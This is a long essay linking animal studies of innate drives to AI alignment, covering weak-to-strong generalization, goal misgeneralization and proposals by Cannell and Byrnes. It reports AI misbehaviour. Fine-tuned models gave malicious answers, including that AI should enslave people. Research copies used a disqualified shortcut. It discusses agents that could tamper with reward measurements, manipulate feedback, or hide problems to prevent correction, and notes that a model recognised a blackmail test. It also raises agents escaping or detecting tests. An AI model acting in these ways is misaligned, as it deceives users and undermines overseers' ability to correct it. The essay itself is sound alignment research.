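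After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that imitate the body's signals of sodium shortage. The rats had never been in this state before. The next day the levers came out again, but no liquid followed. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. The sugar lever attracted them as much as before, and they still ignored the third one.

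This is hard to explain if the brain stores only one learned value for each cue. Under the temporal-difference rule, 50 doses of disgusting liquid would have given the lever a negative V, and V would have stayed negative until the rats tasted the salt again and liked it. Yet they approached the lever before tasting the salt again, and over 80% of them made some of the licking movements that rats make when something tastes good.

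Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula based on *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009):

value of the cue = r + log κ + γ · V(next)

Here r is what the rat has learned about the cue, κ stands for the state of its body, and the last term is the discounted value of what comes later. During training κ is 1, so log κ is 0. Suppose r is −2 and the last term is 0. If the sodium shortage raises log κ to 5, the value rises from −2 to 3.

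But a κ that applied to every cue would also have made the other two levers more attractive. The brain must therefore have known that this lever meant salt, separately from knowing that it meant something unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge draw the same conclusion and suggest that the rats used a memory of the taste itself.

A readout that predicts the taste of salt, rather than reward, could do this job. Let s be its prediction, and let n be an innate signal that is −1 when the body has enough sodium and +1 when it has too little. An innate circuit could then compute

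value = n · s

If s is 0.9 for the salt lever, its value changes from −0.9 to 0.9 as soon as n changes sign, without the rat relearning anything. A lever that doesn't predict salt has s = 0, so its value doesn't change. The experiment doesn't prove that rats have such a readout, since the lever might instead make them recall the taste vividly enough to trigger their innate reactions to it. Either way, the innate need acts on something the rat has learned to predict.

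Later observations fit this account. When the researchers gave the salty liquid again on the same day, the rats showed about 40 times as many signs of pleasure as before. Five days later, with their sodium back to normal, they had partly gone back to avoiding the lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution in the meantime. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found a matching change in the reward signal. Tasting salt normally lowers the activity of a rat's dopamine neurons, but after sodium loss it raised their activity more than sugar had.

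Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that earlier training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find a lever attractive. They also contrast their result with experiments in which rats had to remember which action had brought them salt, and generally didn't seek it until they had tasted it again while salt-depleted. So an innate need can immediately change the value of a cue in front of the animal, but it doesn't automatically change the value of every plan that would satisfy the need. The reason for this difference would matter to a programmer who hopes to steer an AI's planning with innate signals.

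### How abstract the learned targets are

Most of these cases require only sensory features, such as the taste of salt or the sound of a tutor's song. Newborn spiny mice imprint on a smell, and those exposed to cinnamon or cumin prefer that smell for up to ten days. Turner can accept all this. The experiments on faces suggest that early looking habits may influence whether and where a face concept forms, but they don't show an innate signal picking out a concept that had already formed without it.

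Imprinting comes closest to what Cannell describes, because chicks can recognise an individual and link different views of a hen. McCabe also reports an experiment in which some ducklings imprinted on a pair of objects of the same shape and others on a pair of different shapes. When they then chose between two new pairs, one matching and one not, they preferred the pair with the familiar relation. They did the same when the pairs matched or differed in colour. Since the objects were new, the ducklings can't have relied on remembered shapes, so they must have learned something as abstract as "same" or "different".

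However, the ducklings probably took in many properties of the pair at once, including its shapes and colours, and the experimenters chose a test in which only the relation could guide them. The innate signal therefore hardly singled out "same" as the thing to follow. The example of the child with the cinnamon buns has the same problem.

The salt experiment shows that an innate need can change the effect of a learned prediction without any new training, something imprinting leaves unclear. Combining the two, one might suppose that an innate signal first selects an abstract concept and innate needs then act on it. None of the experiments described here has demonstrated both steps for a concept that lacks a characteristic look, sound, smell or taste.

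Justice and honesty are concepts of this kind, and they would be very difficult to test. The experimenters could replace the hen with a box, hide every face, or change a rat's need for salt because they had a good idea of what the innate signal might be. Nobody has identified a comparable signal for honesty. Even if someone proposed one, such as a steady gaze or a calm voice, researchers would need to raise children among people who showed it only when they lied, and then see whether the children came to value lying. Animals couldn't replace the children, because it would be hard to tell whether a monkey valued honesty or simply preferred companions who had shared food with it.

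## What artificial learners acquire from a simple training signal

Researchers can train a computer program on a misleading signal, but nobody can raise children that way to see what they come to value. The researchers choose the signal and everything that accompanies it, then test whether the program has learned the intended concept, the signal's own feature or something else.

### Learning about hands from moving objects

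Hands are hard for a program to discover by itself, because they are small, constantly change shape and rarely stand out in a picture. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, gave a program a crude built-in detector for what they call mover events, in which something moves up to a stationary thing and the stationary thing then moves or changes. The program divides each video frame into small square cells and reports an event when four things happen in a cell:

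1. The cell stays the same for at least two seconds.
2. Motion enters the cell and leaves it again within a second.
3. The cell stays the same for another two seconds.
4. It now looks different from how it looked in step 1.

A hand picking up a cup produces this sequence, but a ball rolling past doesn't, because the table looks the same afterwards. The detector doesn't have to recognise the hand, the cup or any other object.

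Ullman and colleagues compared this signal with more general ways of finding interesting parts of a video. For each method, they took 2,500 image patches and counted how many contained a hand.

| How the program chose the patches | Patches with a hand |
|---|---|
| Parts that stand out visually | 0.5% |
| Parts likely to contain some object | 0.2% |
| Parts typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
| Parts with a lot of motion | 16.8% |
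| Mover events | 64.7% |

They then trained a classifier with the mover patches as examples of hands and nearby patches as counterexamples. About a third of the mover patches showed something other than a hand, but the classifier's most confident detections were right 97% of the time. The wrong patches probably had too little in common for the classifier to learn them as a group.

At this stage the program found only 2% of the hands in the test videos, mostly hands in the act of grasping something. So it had first learned a concept narrower than "hand" and closer to the training signal itself. Two further built-in mechanisms broadened this concept. The program followed each detected hand for up to two seconds and added the new shapes it took on to the examples. It also learned where hands are in relation to the face, shoulders and arms, which let it find hands of unfamiliar shape. The new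 shapes then helped it recognise hands in new positions, and the process repeated. After three rounds, the program did almost as well as one trained on hands labelled by people.

The final test used videos of people gesturing without touching any objects. Nothing in these videos would count as a mover event, so the program's success showed that it had learned the target and not the proxy. One reason is that the classifier saw only still patches, while a mover event unfolds over several seconds, so the classifier couldn't learn the detector's own feature. This satisfies the condition on rival features from the example of the chick and the cow.

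What the program learned still depended on its surroundings. If a mechanical claw had moved all the objects, the program would presumably have learned to recognise claws. Ullman and colleagues similarly predict that if young monkeys often saw an artificial device move things, brain regions specific to hands might come to represent the device as well.

A more obvious training signal worked badly. Infants often see their own hands, so the researchers trained another classifier on videos from a camera near the wearer's head. When it was set to find 2% of freely moving hands, about 15% of its detections were correct, and it almost never recognised hands that were handling objects. Nearly all its training patches showed hands, but from the wrong point of view, so the accuracy of the labels mattered less here than whether they covered the right cases.

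### From hands to gaze

The program also learned from mover events to tell where a person is looking. People usually look at an object just before they pick it up. At the start of each event, the program stored a picture of the person's face together with the direction from the face to the event. To estimate where a new face was looking, it found the ten most similar faces in its memory and averaged their directions. Its accuracy on people it had never seen approached that of two adults who judged the same pictures.

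Contrary to Asterisk's summary, the learned hand detector plays no part in learning the second concept, because the mover events already supply the directions. The experiment therefore shows that one crude signal can teach two concepts, but not that a learned concept can serve as the signal for the next one, as Cannell's account of jealousy requires.

It is also less clear for gaze than for hands that the program learned the target. The researchers treated the direction of the object the person touched as the right answer, so a program that had learned where the person was about to reach would have scored just as well as one that had learned where the person was looking. Separating the two would require pictures of people reaching for one thing while looking at another.

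Both results depended on a good deal of built-in help. The program had a ready-made face detector, and the videos came from a fixed camera, most of them with actors at a table. It is also an open question whether infants detect mover events innately, and Ullman and colleagues allow that infants may learn to do so early on. In his doctoral thesis on the same experiments, *Using Motion and Internal Supervision in Object Recognition*, Harari (2012) calls the method internal supervision because the labels come from the program's own processing of the video.

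### A strong model with a weak teacher

In the hand experiment, the learner formed its concept from the labelled patches, but proxy matching assumes that the concept already exists when the crude labels arrive. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this second case at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. To learn what would happen if people had to train AI systems more capable than themselves, they trained a strong model on faulty labels from a weak model, which stood in for the people.

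One of their experiments closely resembles a readout in a brain. The strong model was an image network that had learned from pictures without any labels. The teacher was AlexNet, an older network that names the object in a picture correctly 56.6% of the time. The researchers froze the strong network and fitted a linear probe to its activity, using AlexNet's answers as labels. The probe reached 64.2%. A probe fitted to the correct labels reached 74.9%, which they treated as the most the strong network could achieve. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

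share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The student scored 64.2, compared with 56.6 for its teacher and 74.9 for a student trained on correct labels. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between those two scores, or about 42%.

Their main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions about topics such as ethics and common sense, strong students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with the weakest teachers, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when teacher and student were close in ability, but close to none of it with the weakest teachers.

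The third task, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, is the closest of the three to learning a value. Students usually recovered only about 10% on it.

### When the student copies the errors

The teacher's accuracy alone doesn't determine what the student learns. To show this, Burns and colleagues built teachers whose errors had different patterns. They recorded a language model's internal activity as it read science questions, and trained a weak teacher on only the first part of that activity. The student could use all of it, so it could reproduce everything the teacher did, including the mistakes, and it hardly improved on the teacher.

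They then replaced the teacher's labels with correct ones and flipped some at random until the error rate matched the teacher's. The student did much better than these labels, because nothing in the questions predicted which ones were wrong. In a third version, they added random flips to the weak teacher's labels. The student ended up about as accurate as the teacher had been before the flips, having learned the teacher's systematic errors but not the random ones.

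In the most extreme test, every question included an added sentence that revealed the teacher's answer. The share of the gap that students recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. The added sentence plays the same role as "large moving thing" in the chick's brain.

More examples don't solve this. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, for a simplified mathematical model, that a student trained on a biased teacher's labels doesn't converge on the true answers. *Trust Functions* (2026) reviews evidence that confident errors do much more damage on cases unlike those the student trained on, and proposes learning which of the teacher's labels to trust.

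More training can even make the student worse. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, it often improved at first and then declined before it had seen every example once. Stopping training at the best moment raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language questions, but identifying that moment required the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from theory and advises against excessive training on weak labels. A short critical period would likewise protect a chick from excessive training.

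Burns and colleagues also found a way to make the student rely less on the teacher as training goes on. They trained it towards a mixture of the teacher's label and its own best guess:

label used = (1 − α) · teacher's label + α · student's guess

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own answer, rises from 0 to 0.75 during the first fifth of training. Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 0.3 that an answer is correct, and the student rates it as more likely correct than not. The student first trains towards 0.3. Once α reaches 0.75, it trains towards 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language questions rose from about 25% to nearly 80%.

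This method is a working version of Cannell's idea that the learned concept gradually replaces the innate proxy. A student that has settled on the wrong concept will reinforce it, a risk that Byrnes's alternative avoids. The method helped less, or did harm, when teacher and student were close in ability. Even with this method, students recovered less than 5% of the gap on average when the added sentence revealed the teacher's answer.

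The larger the student, the less often it repeated its teacher's mistakes, although it had more capacity to do so. This surprising result gives some reason for optimism, but the researchers warn that it may not hold for human teachers. The teachers in their experiments were small language models, which the students had never practised predicting, whereas a model trained on human writing gets a lot of practice at predicting people and their mistakes. That practice would make it easy to learn the reporter that imitates people, described in the case of the guarded diamond.

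### Why the concept has to be there first

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model, in which it learns to predict a very large amount of text. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of partly trained versions of two families of language models. The models began to outperform their weak teachers only later in pretraining, and the change was fairly abrupt. Success correlated with how strongly a model represented concepts as directions in its activity, which is also what lets a linear probe read them.

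They explain this with a mathematical model in which the true concept is a direction in a space with very many dimensions. Let D be the distance between the student's current direction and the true one. If D is small enough to begin with, training on the teacher's labels pulls the student towards the truth with a strength of at least

μD² − φD

where μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull and φ is the most that the teacher's bias can distort the pull. The expression is positive as long as D is greater than φ/μ. If μ is 0.5 and φ is 0.1, the student is sure to approach the truth until it is 0.2 away, and after that there is no guarantee. A student that starts in a random direction never gets this far. In a space of so many dimensions its direction has almost nothing in common with the true one, and under the assumptions of the model it fails even with correct labels.

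Cannell's proposal depends on a similar order of events. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that under other assumptions, students can surpass their teachers without pretraining, so their result applies better to language models than to learners in general.

What a model learns from reinforcement also depends on its earlier training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to reason with few examples, with noisy rewards or with rewards the models generated themselves. In the models that learned something general, reward and performance on new problems rose together for a long time. Models whose reward quickly reached its maximum had mostly memorised. A small model that failed in all three settings succeeded after further pretraining on relevant text and training on worked solutions. The reward was no better, but the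 model had more suitable concepts for it to reinforce.

Researchers have since tried to maximise the share of the gap recovered. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent a week tuning existing methods on a pair of small models and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, but gave no significant improvement on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so one copy had the student choose that answer and ignore the teacher, a trick the researchers disqualified. The copies could also have every idea scored against correct answers, which nobody would have in the situation the experiment is meant to represent.

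### The agent that ran past the coin

A training signal can be correct every time and still teach an agent the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent got a reward for reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

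The reward function contained no mistake, but "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward couldn't distinguish between them. The agent learned to run to the right, which was neither the target nor a feature of the reward signal. This was presumably easier to learn than looking for a coin.

The agent missed the coin much less often when the researchers moved it in only 2% of the training levels, so even a few levels that separate getting the coin from reaching the end can make a large difference. In 1,000 levels, running to the end may earn no reward in about 20.

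Ordinary training may do too little to correct mistakes in such rare levels, because they hardly lower the average reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues examined this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They proved that an agent can come close to the highest average reward while pursuing the wrong goal. They also tried methods that look for levels where the agent's reward falls furthest short of the best possible, and train it more on those. In simple grid worlds, these methods made the wrong goal less common, though they didn't always eliminate it. They only help if the designer's collection of levels includes some where the right and wrong goals lead to different behavior, and if the reward is correct in those levels.

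Behaviour can also make a learned goal look simpler than it is. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese near the top right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent often went to the corner anyway. A group that included Turner later examined this network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They found eleven channels, or groups of units, that tracked the position of the cheese, and they could partly redirect the agent by changing the activity in those channels. So the agent had learned about the cheese as well as the corner, and which one it went to depended on the maze.

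### Narrow training, broad change

Language models already have many concepts before value training begins, so even a narrow signal can select a very broad one. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were clearly malicious, including some that said AI should enslave people. The original model almost never gave such answers.

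The code alone wasn't enough to cause this. The researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for it to use in a computer security class. That copy didn't become malicious in general. The result seems to depend on the kind of assistant the examples suggest. Someone who secretly gives a beginner dangerous code probably wishes them harm, unlike someone who supplies it for a lesson.

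In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found internal evidence for this explanation. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after such fine-tuning. One feature that became more active had responded, in ordinary text, mainly to the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in a normal model produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in a fine-tuned model made the answers less malicious. The model had learned the concept in pretraining, and fine-tuning made the model act on it.

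It is still puzzling that the model doesn't learn the narrower lesson, "write insecure code", which fits the examples just as well. Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated this in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). They could train a model to give bad advice on one subject only, but they had to penalise changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training favoured the general change, which fitted the examples with a smaller adjustment to the weights and was more robust to random disturbance.

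In the chick example, the brain could learn "mother" rather than "large moving thing" only if it had some bias towards "mother". These experiments suggest that pretrained models have strong biases of this sort, towards broad concepts that organise a lot of human text. Such a bias would be very useful to a designer who wanted to instil honesty with a limited set of examples. But the designer does not choose which concept the bias favours, and in this case it favoured one that nobody had tried to select.

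### Calling a concept by its name

A designer can also reach a concept in a language model by using the word for it. In a test of moral judgement, Burns and colleagues gave the model a statement and told it to respond with 1 if the statement was correct or just, and with 0 otherwise. Smaller models did badly on tasks posed this way. For the largest, instructions with five worked examples often worked about as well as fine-tuning on correct labels.

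Developers also train models on written principles. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced one such method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The model writes an answer, criticises it against a principle such as avoiding harm, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the revised answers. In a second stage, a model judges which of two answers better follows the principles, and its choices supply the reward.

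This helps greatly with the address problem. A language model learns its concepts in pretraining, before anyone trains its values. Words enter the network at a known place in a known code, and pretraining has already connected them to whatever the network uses to represent trees, justice or harm. The answer also comes out at a known place. The designer can therefore build a reward on the model's judgement of what is harmful without finding out where "harm" is stored. A genome shares no such language with the brain it builds. The method also works for concepts with no characteristic look or sound, such as being cheated, for which Turner couldn't think of a proxy.

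On this view, the main remaining task is to elicit what the model already knows. Burns and colleagues reason that a model that can write complicated code should also have some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. They also assume that future systems will have a natural concept of something like honesty, and that this concept will extend to difficult cases as people would want if they understood everything the system does.

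That assumption could fail. Pretraining ties the word "honest" to the way people use it, and people apply it to cases they can judge. In a case that only the model understands, its answer may reflect either what people would call honest or what would be honest given all the facts, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Burns and colleagues point out that many of their test questions probably resembled pretraining text, and that knowledge no person has written down may be harder to bring out. The image network that learned from AlexNet is some evidence that such knowledge can be brought out, since its own training included no labels.

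A model can have a perfect concept of honesty and still not act on it. The models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned presumably still understood harm, since recommending harmful actions requires understanding harm quite well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could also represent a preference and still argue against it. For the AI that scored plans by profit and clean rivers, words give the designer access to the quantity "clean river", but its weight b still depends on training.

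Training on written principles is meant to set that weight, but it relies on rewards and examples, so it is open to the same ambiguity as any other signal. A model that always follows the principle of honesty in training may have learned to value honesty, or to produce whatever a judge who has read the principles would approve of. The two lead to different behavior only where the judge is mistaken. Burns and colleagues also note that Constitutional AI still begins with a phase of training on human ratings, and predicting human preferences was the task on which their students did worst. Letting the strong model first read the conversations without the ratings raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points, perhaps because it made the relevant concepts more prominent before the model was trained on the weak labels.

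How much this matters for Turner's original problem depends on how future AI learns. Asterisk reports that Byrnes doesn't expect language models to lead to general intelligence. He expects it to come from systems that keep learning throughout their lives and use their model of the world to plan for reward, as he thinks the brain does. If the reward is active from the start, such a system's values begin to form before it understands any words, and the designer faces the same problem as the genome. If developers instead keep starting from models trained on most of what people have written, they can refer to the concepts they want, and the main difficulty is getting the system to act on them.

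## Proposals to build innate signals into AI

Most proposals to build innate signals into AI exist only as plans. Cannell and Byrnes both expect future AI to learn much as a brain does, with a reward that is active before the agent understands any words. They would build in signals that lead such an agent to care about others. Turner and Pope hope that well-chosen rewards and experiences will be enough. The company AE Studio trains language models to process text about others more like the way they process text about themselves.

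### Cannell's simulated childhood

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes raising AI agents in closed simulated worlds, called simboxes (simulation sandboxes), to find designs that grow up altruistic. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". Cannell thinks agents raised together will learn what the others want without special help, because they need to predict one another's behavior. Connecting this knowledge to an agent's own motives is harder because of information inaccessibility.

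Cannell's agents would grow up in four steps:

1. The agent starts out seeking its own empowerment, roughly the range of future outcomes it can bring about. This makes it explore and acquire skills.
2. It learns a world model, which comes to include other agents and their goals.
3. Proxy matching, or something like it, connects this model of the others to the part of the agent that scores its plans.
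4. The agent's own empowerment gradually gives way to the good of the others.

One way to write the score of a plan is

score = (1 − λ) · E_self + λ · (w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + …)

where E_self is the agent's own empowerment, E₁, E₂ and so on are the empowerment of the others, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the agent grows up. Cannell suggests larger weights w for agents who are themselves altruistic. He calls the timing tricky. If λ rises too early, the agent may learn too little about the world and about the others. If it rises too late, the designers may have a powerful selfish agent on their hands.

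### What empowerment measures

Health, money and knowledge make almost any long-term goal easier to reach, so an AI that gave people more of these could help them without knowing their goals. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment in 2005. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* presents it as a nearly universal goal that designers can use instead of writing and adjusting a new one for every case.

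Let A be the actions an agent takes over the next few steps, and S the state of the world afterwards. Then

empowerment = max I(A; S)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that A reveals about S, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. In a world without chance, this equals log₂ of the number of different states the agent can reach. Suppose a woman in a locked room can reach 8 different places within ten steps. Her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If someone unlocks the door and she can reach 32 places, it rises to 5 bits. If she dies, only one outcome is left, and log₂ 1 = 0.

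The original measure of empowerment used the agent's later observations instead of the state of the world. Cannell points out in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that an agent could then score well by standing in front of a mirror, so he prefers to use states. Some states, though, are reachable only in theory. For example, some sequence of keystrokes would give anyone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but nobody can compute it. Cannell suggests counting only states an agent could realistically bring about.

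He also describes experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues, who tested a version of the altruistic goal. An assistant tried to increase the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach, without knowing anything about the leader's reward. In a simple grid world, it opened a door for the leader. If it planned far enough ahead, it also moved aside to let the leader through a tunnel to a large reward. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the tunnel, because an agent in a tunnel has few choices. In a game of tag, assistants with this goal outperformed assistants that learned by direct supervision.

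Cannell acknowledges that these assistants didn't have to find the leader in a complex learned world model. The experiments therefore support the goal, but they did not test whether an innate proxy could connect an agent to it.

Byrnes doubts that people would want an AI with this goal. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), he points out that people use power to get other things, such as beauty, friendship and fun. A woman who spends her savings on a long journey has fewer options afterwards. An AI whose only goal was to maximize her future options would have a reason to change her so that she didn't want to spend her savings.

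Cannell replies that the AI could aim to maximise people's power at a particular date, say 2048, so that its goal would not depend on how they used that power in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this would avoid the problem. Cannell also accepts that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want, so the AI would still need to learn their short-term wishes separately, which he expects to be much easier than modelling all their values.

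### Where the proxy would come from

In the third step, the agent needs an innate proxy for something like "this is good for someone else". Cannell suggests two sources.

Engineers could copy the brain's empathy system, including its detectors for signs of emotion. Cannell finds this rather complex and prefers to take the proxy from another AI. Designers would first train some agents, or only their world models, in a simulation. They would then use debugging tools to find the circuits that represent what other agents want, prune the rest, and build these circuits into the next agents as a proxy. Evolution can't copy learned circuits from one brain to another this way. The next agents could store their own version of the concept of what others want anywhere, because proxy matching would find it by its correlation with the proxy.

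A simulation would make the circuits easier to find, because the designers could inspect every agent's mind and set up situations where they know what each one wants. But the circuits may not work outside the simulation. Cannell himself says that an agent raised in a cartoon world would have senses adapted to cartoons. A circuit from such an agent might recognise distress in a cartoon face but not in a real one.

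After a design passes its tests in simulation, developers still have to train the AI in the real world, which requires a proxy that works there. In a discussion with Cannell, Byrnes asked whether anyone could write a program today that computes the proxy, run it while walking around town and see what it outputs. If not, he asked, what research would make that possible?

Cannell answered with the same two sources. He added that neuroscientists might already be doing part of the work, or at least could. They could scan people's brains while having them read or imagine emotional scenes and make decisions. He cited two reviews of brain-imaging research and mentioned studies of empathy in rats. Byrnes replied that he and Cannell seemed to mostly agree.

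Cannell's answer was, in effect, "not yet". He named research that might lead to such a program, but it is not very encouraging. One of the two reviews he named says that many studies have tried and failed to locate basic emotions in the brain. Even a successful scan would only show what happens in the brain of someone who feels sympathy, whereas an AI needs a function that turns camera images and sound into a number.

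Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about how many innate social reactions there are to copy. Byrnes expects about thirty, and suspects that Cannell expects about five. If Byrnes is right, a proxy based on a few obvious signs of emotion would leave out much of what makes people considerate.

### Testing whether the agents are altruistic

In a simbox, designers would create situations in which the agents' interests conflict, and panels of people would score how well each agent served the others. The agents would never learn their scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges. In the most demanding test, one agent would gain magical powers and win control of its world. It could then give up its own life to bring all the others back to life, or keep its power permanently and leave the others dead. The designers could also copy the losing agents out of several such worlds and let them choose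 which world they would rather live in.

The agents must not suspect that they are being tested, so Cannell would raise them in low-technology worlds where they have no concept of a computer and magic takes the place of technology. Religion is a harder problem, because an agent who expects a god to reward kindness has a selfish reason to be kind. The designers would need worlds without such beliefs, or with gods who judge people by something other than kindness.

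Cannell doesn't want to use this method to test powerful agents that have read the internet, because they might escape or realise they are being tested. This excludes language models, which get most of their knowledge from internet text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the fictional blackmail scenario as a test, which helped keep it from resorting to blackmail.

Byrnes supports simbox testing as an extra layer of protection. He would rather use the tests to look for failures predicted by a theory than to find a training method by trial and error. He also worries about what the simulation leaves out, since a method that produces kind agents in a world without computers might produce unkind ones in a world with them.

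Cannell replies that people born in AD 0 and people born in 2000 differ little in how much they care about others, and that any useful design should be at least as robust. The comparison fits his plan to retrain a successful design outside the simulation. But human faces and voices have hardly changed in 2,000 years, so both groups' innate detectors had the same things to detect. The difference between simulated and real faces could be much larger.

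### Copying human social instincts

Byrnes distinguishes two ways to make a brain-like AI safe. Designers could pick a specific goal and try to install it, or they could copy the innate drives behind human kindness and rely on the goals that develop from them. He recommends working on both, but is somewhat more optimistic about copying the drives, because people show that such drives can produce kindness. The procedure would be roughly as follows:

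1. Researchers work out which circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem produce human social drives.
2. Programmers turn these into a reward function and other innate signals, and weaken or leave out the drives behind spite and lust for power.
3. They train an agent with these signals in suitable surroundings.
4. They use simulations and tools that read the agent's internal activity to check whether it has developed the values they predicted.

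A good upbringing can't replace the first two steps. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, and some of these experiments ended in terrible injuries. According to *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, if programmers gave MuZero, a program that learns to play games, a reward function that always returned 0, it would make random moves forever and never come to pursue justice.

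Raising an AI in a human family would also be slow. An AI whose hardware ran a thousand times faster than a brain could get through twenty years of experience in about a week, but not if it had to spend thousands of hours talking to people at their speed. Byrnes thinks it might learn much of what it needs from videos instead. People could label these in advance so that, for example, the AI would get a reward for paying attention to a happy character. Designers would then have labels that a genome lacks, though he admits that the idea sounds stupid.

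*Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which Byrnes first posted in 2024 and revised as a preprint in May 2026, sketches how a thought such as "he is insulting me" might trigger an innate reaction. His proposal combines crude visual detectors and Thought Assessors with two further controls in the brainstem. One draws attention to something involuntarily, and the other changes how fast a readout learns.

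Controlling the learning rate could help the father at the office, whose readout might otherwise stop responding to thoughts of his absent baby. Suppose the response starts at 0.9. If the learning rate α is always 0.5, ten thoughts of the absent baby reduce the response to 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If the brainstem raises α to 0.5 only when a detector fires and otherwise keeps it at 0.01, the same ten thoughts reduce the response only to 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.81. The readout can still learn quickly from real babies, because they trigger the detector.

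In two posts from 2025, Byrnes described two rewards that such a mechanism might produce, which he calls sympathy reward and approval reward. Sympathy reward makes it pleasant to think of a friend as happy and unpleasant to think of her in pain. With an enemy the effect reverses, producing schadenfreude. Approval reward makes it pleasant for a person to believe that those they like or admire think well of them. Byrnes traces pride, respect for norms and the pursuit of status partly to approval reward.

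A very simple sympathy reward would be

r = c · p

where p is the predicted pleasure of the other person (negative for pain), and c is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. A programmer could remove schadenfreude by replacing −1 with 0. Byrnes does think that the circuits behind compassion and schadenfreude are separate enough to adjust independently, though he expects side effects. But p and c both have to come from readouts, and the formula is useless if these have found the wrong concepts. An agent whose p tracked smiles instead of pleasure would get its reward from a friend who was smiling through her pain.

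Even a correct copy of human social instincts would not guarantee a kind AI, because the AI would probably have no human body or childhood and might be far more intelligent than any person. Byrnes therefore wants to understand how social instincts and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, rather than rely on the AI's resemblance to people. That understanding is a long way off. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, another part of his introductory series, gives examples only to illustrate the kind of algorithm researchers should look for.

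### The dispute over the "Era of Experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton predicted that AI would soon learn mainly from its own experience rather than from human data. Its rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as exam results. A second network would combine these measurements into one reward, and user feedback would adjust that network. If a user asked for help getting fit, for example, the reward might depend on her heart rate, sleep and step count.

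Byrnes objected that this leaves the alignment problem unsolved. An agent that plans ahead to increase its reward has no reason to care about the user, and it could raise the reward by tampering with the measurements or manipulating her feedback. Silver and Sutton expected people to correct a bad reward function when they noticed signs of trouble. That works only if the agent can't hide the signs or prevent the correction.

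In proxy-matching terms, Silver and Sutton propose a set of proxies and a way to improve them, but no mechanism that would make the agent care about the person rather than the measurements. Feedback could still help while the agent is weak, because it can separate goals that the first measurements don't distinguish. For example, if the user complains when the agent tells her to leave her step counter on the washing machine, the second network can learn to penalise such advice.

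Byrnes thinks we can't count on ordinary language to specify the goal of an AI that discovers its own plans in pursuit of reward. Chatbots already follow instructions sensibly, but he thinks this comes from imitating people. In the new version of his series, he therefore gives reward function design a larger place in his list of research priorities. He doesn't think tools for reading an AI's concepts will be enough by themselves, because a brain-like AI might have millions of concepts and would keep changing them, and a company that paused its AI to study them could lose out to a less careful competitor.

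### Mapping the brain's steering circuits

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argues for mapping the brain's steering circuits in detail, which could speed up Byrnes's first step. If researchers knew which cells receive signals from the senses and from learned readouts, and which cells send out rewards, they could check a proposed social instinct against the wiring.

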